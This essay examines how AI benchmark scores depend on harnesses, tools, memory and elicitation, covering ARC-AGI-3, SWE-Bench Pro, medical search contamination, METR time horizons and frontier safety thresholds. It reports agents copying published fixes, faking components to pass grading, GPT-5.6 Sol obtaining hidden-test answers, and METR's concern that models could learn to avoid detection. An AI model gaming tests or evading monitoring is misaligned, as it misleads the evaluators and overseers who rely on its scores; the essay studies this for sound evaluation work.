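Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses and that Astra's like-for-like score is 62.7%. Using 62.7% corrects the comparison between the two models, but that doesn't make it the better measure of what Astra can do. The headline's contrast between harness and model depends on counting the model's memory as part of the harness.

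### Restoring a memory and adding a solver

The Provider Adapter passes Astra's earlier reasoning back to it, whole or condensed. It gives Astra no program to call, and Astra itself makes every inference about the game. Both columns of the table are therefore bare-model scores, and the scaffold alone causes the gap between them.

ARC Prize cannot see the retained reasoning, and *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a developer could run tools behind its API without the tester knowing. ARC Prize leaves tools switched off in its requests, but outsiders must still take it partly on trust that a closed model used none.

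ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold from the Duke team that gave the model an outside program. The scaffold writes every board, action and result to a log file, which the model searches with shell commands or Python programs it writes itself (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *PRO-LONG*). In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols, and it used a fourth to check its predictions against what had happened. ARC Prize gives no score for this run and says that PRO-LONG results measure the model and its tools together.

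An example from Fox and colleagues shows what the interpreter contributes. In one game the player steers two blocks through a maze at once. GPT-5.5 worked out the rules, wrote them as a Python function, and added a breadth-first search, which tries all routes of one move, then all routes of two moves, and so on. The search found routes of more than 50 moves. In PRO-LONG the model scored 100% on this game in all five runs. With the same coding tools but no log, it averaged 34.2%.

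PRO-LONG supplies memory as well as computation, so one has to ask which of them raises the score. The researchers gave GPT-5.5 the log and added tools step by step on the public games:

| What GPT-5.5 had | Score |
|---|---|
| Log, file reading only | 23.1% |
| Log, plus text search | 27.2% |
| Log, plus Python | 38.3% |
| Log, plus file writing and editing | 41.2% |
| All of these tools, no log | 24.0% |

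The model scores almost the same with the log and only file reading as it does with the full set of tools and no log. With both the log and the full set of tools, it scores 17 to 18 points higher than in either case. The gain depends on having both, just as Codex needed both written steps and an interpreter to solve word problems. The 11.1 points from Python cannot all be attributed to computation, because the model also used Python to search the log.

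### What the human testers had

ARC Prize sets PRO-LONG results apart mainly because it compares models with people. The people it tested sat in a San Francisco test centre for 90 minutes, saw each game once, and had no code interpreter or scratchpad. A person might also do better with a program that searches for routes, so comparing a model that has one with a person who doesn't would partly measure the program.

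The same argument favours retained reasoning. ARC Prize says that people and models received the same information and could take the same actions in the game. But the testers could remember why they had made each move, which a model can't do if its reasoning is discarded after every move. If a model should have what the testers had, it should keep its reasoning but not have the interpreter, as in the Provider Adapter.

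People and models can't be tested under exactly the same conditions, though. A model's context contains perfect copies of dozens of earlier boards, which no person could remember that well. Written reasoning also works rather like a scratchpad, which the human testers lacked, but removing it to make the test fair would remove the main way current models think. A human baseline can justify leaving out a particular tool, but it can't determine everything a model should be allowed.

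On other benchmarks, the people did have tools. In *GPQA*, Rein and colleagues (2023) asked people with doctoral-level training in other fields to answer graduate-level science questions. They had unrestricted web access, spent more than half an hour per question on average, and got 34% right. Experts in the question's own field got 65%. A model that scores 50% from its weights alone has beaten non-experts who had the web. Under the rule that a model may have what the people had, a fair comparison would give the model a search engine too.

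Rein and colleagues allowed web access to show that a good searcher could not simply look up the answers. The 34% is therefore a check on the questions more than a measure of human ability, and the conditions behind it were not designed as a standard of fairness for other testers to copy. Whether tools belong in a comparison with people depends on which people are being compared and the conditions they work under.

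### Where the agent ends

Some definitions of intelligence do not refer to people at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an agent that receives observations and rewards from an environment and sends actions back. Its choice of action may depend on the whole history of the exchange. They define its intelligence as a weighted sum of its success in all computable environments:

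Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments count for more. Nobody can calculate K in general, so the formula is a definition and not a practical test.

Applying the formula requires first drawing a line between agent and environment. For example, an environment might reward the agent for multiplying two large numbers. An agent that includes the interpreter earns almost the full reward, while the model alone earns much less. The model alone could still do well in a second environment that contains an interpreter it can call, but that environment takes a longer program to describe. If the interpreter adds 20 bits, success there counts for about a millionth as much (2^(−20)), even though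 the model and interpreter do the same work in both cases.

ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the game, so nothing the model does between moves counts against its score. Suppose the human baseline for a level is 50 actions, and a model solves it in 50 moves after running 50 programs. ARC Prize's formula gives it 100%. If the interpreter were part of the environment and each run counted as an action, the score would be (50/100)², or 25%. The benchmark's designers wanted to measure how much experience of a game a player needs, and for that purpose it is reasonable not to count calculation. PRO-LONG's route searches therefore don't lower its score, although they do use tokens and time.

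Memory raises the same problem. Legg and Hutter define an agent as a complete rule for choosing the next action from the history. Astra's weights follow one such rule in the Standard harness and another in the Provider Adapter. By this definition, the two setups are different agents with their own scores, and the definition gives no reason to call either one "the model".

### Skill, intelligence and the developers' knowledge

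Chollet's own theory does give a reason to leave some things out. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he distinguishes skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. In a much simplified form, for a system that has reached a given level of skill:

intelligence ∼ difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

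A system that starts out with the solution has a large denominator, so its success is little evidence of intelligence. The scaffold that replays human solutions is the extreme case. It plays the public games perfectly, but all of the intelligence involved came from the people who first solved them.

This theory explains the distinction Chollet made in July. Retained reasoning adds no knowledge of the games, so it doesn't change the denominator, but a scaffold with strategies for the games adds a great deal of knowledge. WorldModeler, another scaffold for ARC-AGI-3, has helper scripts, two assistant agents and a prompt of about 600 lines that tells the model to write a simulator of each game and keep it up to date. It scored 45.1% on the public games with GPT-5.5. PRO-LONG, whose prompt is about 30 lines, scored 41.2%, so the extra instructions added at most a few points.

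A Python interpreter contains almost no information about unexplained puzzle games, so Chollet's theory does not clearly exclude it. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that even choosing which tools to offer can bring in human knowledge of the benchmark, and the Duke team did develop its approach while working with ARC Prize on these games. Some evidence suggests that the approach is more general. Fox and colleagues also tried PRO-LONG on NetHack, a dungeon game from the 1980s, and let GPT-5.6 play five rounds in a row. Its best result averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. Chollet's theory could allow a general tool that nobody chose with the test in mind. ARC Prize's case for excluding such a tool rests mainly on what its human testers had.

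Developers can also put knowledge of a benchmark into the weights. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less on Witness, a private test with interactive puzzles, than on ARC-AGI-3. This difference doesn't prove that Anthropic trained it on such puzzles, since the two tests may measure different things. But a high score without a scaffold can depend on human preparation as much as a high score with one, and that preparation is much harder to detect when it is in the weights.

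### What a model would do if it tried

Harding and Sharadin's *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) adapts an idea from the philosophy of human abilities. Roughly, a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed if it tried. On this view, one failure proves little, because a model that gives a wrong answer due to a confusing prompt may not have been trying to do the task in the relevant sense.

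GPT-5.6 Sol's low score seems to be a different case. In the official harness, it spent a long time on each move but did poorly because it lost the results of that work. We would naturally say that it was trying in both set-ups, so the conditional must also specify the circumstances in which the model tries. If someone lost at chess because we erased their memory after every move, we would still say they can play chess. By the same reasoning, the circumstances for a language model should include access to its own earlier thoughts, which makes the higher score better evidence of its capability.

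We can include a Python interpreter in the description of the task. "Solve this maze" and "solve this maze with a Python interpreter" are then two capabilities, and GPT-5.5 might have only the second. Either would be the model's own, because in both cases the model is what would succeed if it tried. This seems better than calling one score real and the other artificial, but it means we can't say what a model can do without specifying what it has to work with.

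The word "reliably" matters too. In PRO-LONG, GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% over single runs and 60.1% when scored on the best of five runs on each game. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the higher score overstates what the model can do because it includes games that the model solves only occasionally. Still, someone who can run the model five times and recognise the best run may find that score more useful.

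### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey et al., 2023) distinguishes three kinds of capability. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do in any circumstances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do in its present context, with the tools and permissions available there. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could gain from that context by obtaining further tools or resources.

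All the scores in this dispute measure contextual capabilities, including bare-model scores, since having no tools is also a context. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in one context and 38.3% in another, and Astra scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in another. Describing the scores this way doesn't settle which one is the model's own, but it keeps us from treating the context without tools as neutral.

Reachable capabilities are harder to measure, but PRO-LONG gives some evidence of them. GPT-5.5 without the log had a shell and an empty folder, and built a partial substitute for the log by saving notes and helper programs. About 30% of its tool calls wrote files. When the researchers wiped the folder after every call, GPT-5.5's score fell from 24.0% to 19.9%. Astra even wrote small software libraries for individual games. Both models made these tools themselves, using the place they were given to write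 and run code. An evaluator who lists only the tools supplied at the start will therefore underestimate what a model with a shell can reach.

The best score so far is only a lower bound on a model's absolute capability, and the true limit can be far higher. In April 2026 the official leaderboard had Opus 4.6 at 0.50%, and by July Fox and colleagues had reached 42.4% with the same model using PRO-LONG. The second figure comes from the public games, so the two are not strictly comparable, but a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

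### "Bare" after training with tools

If a developer trains a model with an interpreter, the tool affects the weights, and switching it off for the test does not undo this. Toolformer, for instance, apparently kept some arithmetic it had learned in training even when it could no longer call its calculator. That arithmetic is as much the model's own as anything else it has learned. But a model trained to send every calculation to an interpreter may get little practice in calculating, and may score lower without one than if it had never had a tool.

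One can ask two questions about a model trained with tools. The first is how it performs when no tool is present, which an evaluator can test by disabling tool calls. The second is how capable it would have been if it had been trained without tools. Only a second training run, on the same data but without tools, can answer that, and nobody is likely to pay for one with a leading model. Evaluators answer the first question when they publish a no-tool score, although readers may take the score as an answer to the second.

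How a model was trained also affects which settings a no-tool test should keep. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol with access to its earlier reasoning, so deleting that reasoning removes something the model learned to rely on, just as removing an interpreter would. But the model produces the reasoning itself, whereas an interpreter's results come from another program. A reasonable rule for a no-tool test is to remove outside programs and otherwise keep the conditions in which the model was trained and is normally used. By that rule, Astra's own score on ARC-AGI-3 is the one from the Provider Adapter, between 96.7% and 99.9% depending on effort. The 62.7% score is still useful for comparing Astra with other models in the same minimal interface.

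Even this rule gives different results over time. Users at first had to draw step-by-step reasoning out of a model with worked examples, as with Codex and the word problems, and one could fairly have called it part of the scaffold. Developers later trained models to reason without being asked, and people now count that reasoning as part of the model. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from scaffolds will keep moving behind the API in this way. If so, a bare model in 2028 may do what takes a scaffold in 2026, and "without tools" will not mean the same thing beside the two scores.

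## How can a tool-assisted score be too high or too low?

A score with tools is too high if the model used a tool to get the answer instead of working it out. It is too low if a better set-up would have let the model do more, or if the grader rejected correct work. One test can contain errors in both directions, and they may not cancel out.

### Copied solutions on a coding benchmark

The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro come from open-source projects whose developers have already published fixes, so an agent with internet access can look them up. When Dan and colleagues audited the 731 public tasks for their revised version, they found that a frontier model had copied the published solution word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. Once they blocked GitHub, the site that hosts the code, the model solved only 237 of those 351 tasks.

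The other 114 tasks make up 15.6% of the benchmark, so copying may have raised this model's score by almost 16 points. Some of the 114 may have been unfair rather than too hard for the model, because many tasks were still faulty at that stage of the audit. In 141 of the benchmark's tasks, the hidden tests depended on a name, value or behaviour that the instructions never mentioned, so the published solution passes but a sensible solution written from the instructions may fail. The model may also have failed a few of the 114 on the second run through bad luck.

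A concurrent project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, gives a rough idea of how much luck affects scores. Dan and colleagues report that when the project's researchers blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large imbalance.

Other models copied much less. Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs with the network open, and in 25 of those 32 it downloaded the project the task came from. Even if all 25 had succeeded only because of the download, its score would have been less than 4 points too high.

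Agents also interfered with the grading. The original harness ran the tests in the same environment where the agent had worked, so anything the agent had changed there could affect the result. A few agents that couldn't download a software component made a fake one, and their work passed until the researchers graded it in a different environment. Dan and colleagues also showed that a script could get full marks without changing any source code.

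They responded with three measures. During a run, the agent can now reach only the service that runs the model. Afterwards, the harness applies the agent's changes to a fresh copy of the project and tests that copy, which leaves behind anything altered outside the submitted code. The researchers also search the submissions and transcripts for suspicious downloads and fake components, because a fake inside the submitted code would carry over to the fresh copy. These measures don't stop a model from reproducing a published fix from its training data, and all the published fixes are older than the models tested.

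### Answers found by searching

An agent can usually fix a bug without the web, so an evaluator can turn off web access in a bug-fixing test, but not in a test of what a model can do with a search engine.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied this problem on six sets of medical questions in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026). They mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an agent that searches the web, opens pages and reasons about what it finds. They used another language model to check whether the pages the agent opened contained the answer.

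| Question set | Search disabled | Search enabled | Questions with a leaked answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.7% |
| MMLU, medical part | 92.0% | 94.9% | 7.7% |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical part | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0% |

On MedXpertQA, search raised the score by 12 points. Leaked answers can account for less than 1 point of that gain, because the agent came across them for fewer than 1% of the questions.

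MedMCQA is an older set that many exam-preparation sites have copied, and its leaks were far more common. The agent correctly answered 97.5% of the questions in the main group with leaked answers, compared with 84.4% of those where its searches found only links to sites that might hold the questions. If leaked answers raised accuracy by those 13 points on a quarter of the questions, they added about 3 of the 15 points gained with search. This estimate assumes that the two groups were equally difficult. It may also be somewhat low, because the automatic check found only 83% of the leaks in a hand-labelled sample.

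Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, but this figure is less certain. It appears to come from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% on questions where its searches returned no links to suspicious sites. There are only 77 such questions, and they may differ in difficulty from the full set. On MedQA, by contrast, the agent did better on questions without suspicious links. A model probably searches more when a question is hard, and so finds more links of every kind.

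The amount of leakage also depends on the agent. The commercial agent Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions, while the rate for Tongyi on the full set was below 3%. An evaluator therefore can't measure contamination once for a benchmark and subtract the same amount from every model's score.

Blocking known sites helps, but any list will be incomplete. Wang and colleagues note that Han and colleagues (2025) looked for leaks by matching addresses on Hugging Face, a site that hosts many datasets. This method misses copies on forums and exam sites and flags pages that don't contain the answer. Wang and colleagues recommend isolated environments, published logs of every search and page visit, and questions that are private or newly written. New questions seem the best of these for measuring search, because an isolated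 collection of pages is not the tool people use.

Whether a leaked answer makes a score too high depends on what the score is used for. If someone only needs correct answers to old exam questions, it doesn't matter if the agent finds them on an exam site. But the score would be a poor guide to how the agent handles a new patient, whose diagnosis hasn't been published anywhere.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

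Evaluators who detect cheating still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this choice in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol sometimes obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

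METR was estimating Sol's time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, the method starts with an estimate of how long each task takes a human expert. METR then fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to that length, and the time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. For Sol, the answer depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

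| How METR scored cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates use the same runs, yet the highest is at least 24 times the lowest, mainly because the task suite has few long tasks. METR (2026) more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer when it enlarged the suite in January, but they are still only 31 of 228. A strong model completes most of the shorter tasks, so the few long ones largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of these long tasks, and the upper end of the interval rose to more than five years of full-time work.

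Counting the attempts in which Sol cheated as failures assumes that it would have failed every time without cheating, and counting them as successes assumes that it would always have succeeded. Leaving them out assumes that the remaining tasks are representative, which is unlikely if a model cheats more on tasks it finds hard.

When copying was blocked on SWE-Bench Pro, the model again solved about 68% of the tasks for which it had copied solutions. Scoring all the copied solutions as failures would have greatly understated its ability, while scoring them all as successes would have credited it with 114 tasks that it did not solve again. The best remedy is to fix the fault and rerun the task, though this can be slow and expensive for tasks that take a person many hours.

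METR considers none of its three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research work. Time horizons of 11.3 and 270 hours could lead to very different decisions about safeguards, so the test alone was not enough to make those decisions. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

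METR believes that the wording of the tasks and the scaffold's instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Two evaluators could therefore get different scores from the same model because one stated the rules more clearly.

Reviewing transcripts catches only cheating that leaves visible signs. Sol's cheating was fairly overt, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had picked up similar behaviour inside the company. METR says it could become more worried if a future model showed much less of this behaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A low rate of detected cheating is good evidence of a clean score only if the evaluator has reason to trust the detection.

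### How large the elicitation gap can be

A score can also miss much of what a model can do. Nobody knows the best score a model could reach, so researchers can't measure the elicitation gap directly. Instead, they compare the scores from a modest elicitation effort and a better one, and the gap is at least as large as the difference. Starace cites a result from Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in which Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. The lower score missed almost half of the problems the model could solve with better elicitation.

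This 29-point gap is one case and is not typical. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, switching between three competent scaffolds changed the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 by less than 2 points each. An evaluator who starts with a good set-up may gain little by changing it.

Faulty tasks also lower scores, and better elicitation can't fix them. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. They repaired the instructions for one group of 27 tasks, 18 of which had not been solved by any configuration tested before the repairs. Afterwards, all the frontier systems solved 15 of the tasks. The models could already write this software, but the tests required details that the instructions left out.

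A related problem is that published papers tend to test models weaker than the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models in papers that evaluate language models with the best one available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

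Gringras and Salahshoor call this distance the "publication elicitation gap", but it mostly measures the use of old or cheap models and does not measure how much better the same model would have done with tools. The 10.45-point figure also depends on estimated test dates, because only 18.4% of the full papers state when the tests took place. Among the 746 papers that give a date and test a model with a score on the index, the median gap is 3.52 points. These papers may have been prepared more carefully in other ways too, so the typical gap could lie somewhere between the two figures.

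The audit's findings on reporting are more relevant to elicitation. Only 21.2% of the full papers that test reasoning models report whether reasoning was switched on. About half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. A reader who learns that "AI" failed at a medical task often can't find out whether the model was allowed to reason, search or run code.

Several small omissions can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine settings that each preserve 95% of what a model can do. If the losses are independent, the model keeps

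0.95^9 ≈ 0.63

or 63% of its performance. At 90% per setting, it keeps 39%. Real settings overlap, as when longer reasoning makes up for a missing calculator, so the calculation shows how losses might compound and doesn't estimate any real model's gap.

### Why METR treats its time horizons as lower bounds

METR did only a limited search for good set-ups when measuring its time horizons, so a better set-up could only raise them. It spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and did less for the others. Starace reports that the paper behind the method describes the published values as reasonable lower bounds and proper elicitation as able to make a very large difference.

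A lower bound of this kind holds only if the model's successes are genuine. If METR counted Sol's cheating attempts as successes, 270 hours would be a lower bound only on Sol's performance in a test with those faults. METR's standard rule scores these attempts as failures, which may push the estimate further down. Sol's 11.3 hours is also subject to chance. Its confidence interval starts at 5 hours, so it is a cautious estimate and not a guaranteed minimum.

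Unequal effort also complicates comparisons between models. If one model's scaffold gets three weeks of tuning and another's gets an afternoon, both scores may be valid lower bounds, but the difference between them partly measures the tuning. METR later tested Claude Code and Codex, and neither did clearly better than METR's own scaffolds, which suggests that this source of error is small on METR's tasks. The tests are weaker evidence about what further training or better tools might add.

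### Measuring tools in units of training computation

Scores on different tests are hard to compare. A calculator might add 20 points on one test, while a search engine adds 5 on another, and it isn't obvious which is the bigger improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit called the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

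1. Take a model trained with an amount of computation C and measure its score without the tool.
2. Measure its score with the tool.
3. Estimate the amount C′ with which a model without the tool would reach that second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer, the small model that learned to call a calculator and a search engine, is one of their examples. Training its base model took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. The ratio is

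3.1 × 10²³ / 1.5 × 10²² ≈ 21

A model without tools did worse than the tool-using model even with 20 times the computation, so Davidson and colleagues estimated that the gain from tools was equivalent to a more than 20-fold increase in computation. Teaching the model to use its tools took about 10¹⁹ operations, less than 0.1% of the computation used in its original training.

The gain was smaller on other tests. On general question answering, Toolformer beat OPT, which was trained with about 7 times as much computation, but not GPT-3. On translation, the tool brought no significant improvement, which corresponds to a gain of 1. The measured gains also include the effects of Toolformer's extra training, and the larger models came from different families with different training data.

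Davidson and colleagues applied the method to other techniques that developers can add after training:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser (WebGPT) | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Retrieving similar text (RETRO) | 43 on one test, almost none on two others | Under 3.3% | Up to 1.1 times |
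| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | About 10 times |
| Agent scaffold that explores alternatives (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | About 200 times |

Most of the techniques gave a gain of more than 5, and some gave more than 20. The one-time cost was typically below 1% of the original training cost. Each use can cost much more, but someone who only needs a model to succeed a few times may not care. Many more people can therefore afford to improve an existing model than to train a new one. Davidson and colleagues took all of these figures from other researchers' results on models that are now obsolete.

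### Why the choice of test changes the answer

A compute-equivalent gain depends on how much the technique helps and on how much extra training would have helped. If scores rise by a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase in computation, then

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(points from the technique / points from tenfold computation)

Davidson and colleagues used this formula for LATS on HotpotQA, a test whose questions require several pieces of information. LATS scored 71 and a simpler scaffold scored 32, a difference of 39 points. GPT-4, which they estimate took about ten times as much computation as GPT-3.5, scored 15 points higher than it. That gives

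10^(39/15) ≈ 400

If tenfold computation had raised the score by 30 points instead of 15, the same 39-point improvement would have given a gain of 20 instead of 400. The estimate of 400 is very uncertain because the slope comes from just two models.

The formula gives absurdly high results when extra training hardly helps. One of the techniques combined further training on scientific papers with taking the most common of many answers. Its estimated gain was 6 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1,200,000 on MATH, which has harder ones. Davidson and colleagues say some of these estimates seem implausibly high. When a plain model can't do a task at all, such as looking up today's news, the measure has no meaning because no amount of training computation would match the tool.

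Badly trained comparison models also cause errors. PaLM, the large Google model behind some of the estimates for step-by-step reasoning, had too little training data for its size. A better-trained large model would have scored higher, so a smaller model that reasoned step by step would have matched only a model trained with less computation. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with data from newer models, the gains were much smaller.

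### A forecast built on these gains

If people keep inventing ways to improve finished models, a score that was right at release will later become too low. Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate how quickly this happens. They published *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* in March 2024 as part of risk-assessment work for SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk. They were especially interested in models whose weights are public or stolen, because the developer can no longer control what other people add to them.

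First they reduced each published gain to a rough value for an "average task". They then had to combine techniques that overlap. Multiplying the gains would assume that each one works just as well when the others are already in place. Lifland and colleagues instead raised the smaller gain to a power between 0 and 1. They put WebGPT's browser at 8 and text retrieval at 2, but thought that retrieval would add little to a browser:

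8 × 2^0.2 ≈ 9

Adding Toolformer's tools, with a gain of 7 and a power of 0.3, brought the total for tools to about 16, whereas plain multiplication would have given 112. The researchers combined tools with prompting, scaffolds and other techniques in a similar way and plotted the combined total over time.

The total grew about tenfold a year. Lowering the exponent that controls the overlap between types of technique from 0.6 to 0.3 reduced the growth to about fourfold a year, and raising it to 0.8 increased the growth to about fortyfold. Lifland and colleagues chose these exponents largely by judgement, so the result is better evidence of how uncertain the rate is than of the rate itself. They ask readers not to take the number too seriously.

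They also give reasons why the trend may not continue for any one model. Newer techniques tend to use more computation each time the model runs, so part of the apparent progress comes from this increase. Gains may also run out. They think it would be practically impossible to improve GPT-2, a small model from 2019, enough to match GPT-4 at competitive programming. However, they probably missed many useful techniques.

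By the end of the project, they had doubts about the unit itself. They note that it would probably be very hard to get even a much later model without internet access to beat GPT-4 with access on tasks that require acting online. They tentatively recommend that later work track raw scores and run experiments that keep the base model fixed and add techniques one at a time and together. The factorial experiments with models and scaffolds do part of this, but they rarely cover tools, further training and repeated attempts in the same experiment.

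### Narrowing the gap

The simplest way to improve elicitation is to try more than one scaffold. Starace ran all three of his scaffolds in Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute. For Sol, METR received OpenAI's guide to setting up the Codex harness and could read the model's raw reasoning. Reasoning traces can help an evaluator tell whether a model lacked an ability or only misread an instruction, which is often easy to fix.

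Picking the best of several scaffolds introduces a small upward error. Suppose five scaffolds each have a true success rate of 50%, and an evaluator tests them on 50 tasks each. Chance will typically move each score by about 7 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the five scores will on average be about 8 points too high. As with tuned prompts, the evaluator can correct this by reporting the chosen scaffold's score on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

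Evaluators also need to check whether the model ran out of time or tokens. They can raise the limit in steps, for example by doubling it, until the score stops rising by more than chance would explain. If they have tested only one limit, they can still use the runs that reached it and failed to bound how much it lowered the score. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs reached the 50-minute limit, but 65 of these passed anyway with what the model had written by then. More time could have helped at most the other 13 pass, so the limit lowered Gemini's score by no more than 2 points out of 100.

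A score that has levelled off may still be far below what the model can do. GPT-6 Astra's score in ARC Prize's Standard harness rose by only 3.4 points between the two highest levels of reasoning effort, which looks like the start of a plateau. Letting the model keep its earlier reasoning added almost 36 more points. Testing a model with a larger budget shows only how much more it can do within one set-up.

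Further training can reveal abilities that prompts do not bring out. WebGPT, for instance, learned to use a browser from about 6,200 human demonstrations. Increasing the number of demonstrations eightfold helped more than increasing the model's size from 13 to 175 billion parameters. Such training requires access to the weights or to a developer's training service, which outside evaluators may not have. It also makes the result harder to interpret, because the model may have learned something new. That matters little to an evaluator who wants to know what a well-equipped user could achieve, as long as the training data contain none of the test questions.

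Davidson and colleagues recommend testing for dangerous abilities with the best techniques available at the time, but the result will still go out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor describe 2025 work by the UK AI Security Institute that treats any single benchmark result as a snapshot and tracks how scores change across models and set-ups. Repeating a test on an old model with new tools would show directly how much its score has grown since release.

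### Leaving a safety margin

Developers can also allow for gains they haven't yet measured by adding protective measures at a lower level of ability than the one they consider dangerous. Davidson and colleagues call this a "safety buffer". For example, if a developer considers a score of 50% on some test dangerous and expects better tools to add up to 15 points before the next test, it should add these measures at 35%.

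Another option is to make the test easier to pass. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2023 policy in which Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and considered the threshold met if the model passed half of the tasks. Even a 10% success rate can matter, because someone who can make seven independent attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

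Choosing the size of the margin is hard. A margin based on Pimpale and colleagues' example would be almost 30 points, while one based on the scaffold differences for the strongest models in SWE-Bench Pro V2 would be 2 or less. Too small a margin fails to protect anyone, and too large a margin restricts models that pose little danger. The most relevant evidence would be how much similar models improved on the same kind of task in the months after release.

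A developer can use a smaller margin if it runs the model on its own servers, because it can watch how customers use the model, notice when someone has found a way to make it much more capable, and restrict access. Once the weights are public, the developer can't do any of this, so the margin has to cover every improvement that anyone might make for as long as people use the model.

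## What do existing capability thresholds apply to?

Some of the thresholds set by companies and legislators apply to a model with tools, others to the computation used to train it or to the developer that trained it. The companies' thresholds are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The main laws are the EU AI Act, which has a voluntary Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models, and California's SB 53.

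| Document | What the threshold covers | Tools and scaffolds in testing | Whose resources | Does a new tool trigger a new test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Mostly "the model", in one case "a tool-augmented model" | The best scaffolds available | The attacker in each threat scenario | Yes, if it is a significant new feature that makes the old report inapplicable |
| Anthropic | Models, but for AI research the pace of progress | Version 2: scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts | Version 2: a realistic attacker | Version 2: after six months of accumulated improvements |
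| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Models and the systems built on them | Suitable scaffolds and other additions | No fixed budget | Tests recur, with a margin for progress between them |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, mainly by training computation | Tools are one factor in a wider judgement | Not stated | Not automatically |
| EU Code of Practice | The model, in its expected use | Scaffolds and tools like those in expected use | Realistic attackers | Yes, if it materially changes what the model can do |
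| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above a computation limit | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | A substantially modified model needs a new report |

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy applied until February 2026, when version 3 replaced it.

### Where OpenAI's thresholds mention tools

OpenAI sets thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development.

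A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two definitions. Under the first, "a tool-augmented model" can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Under the second, the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. The second definition doesn't mention tools, although a model could hardly attack a computer without them.

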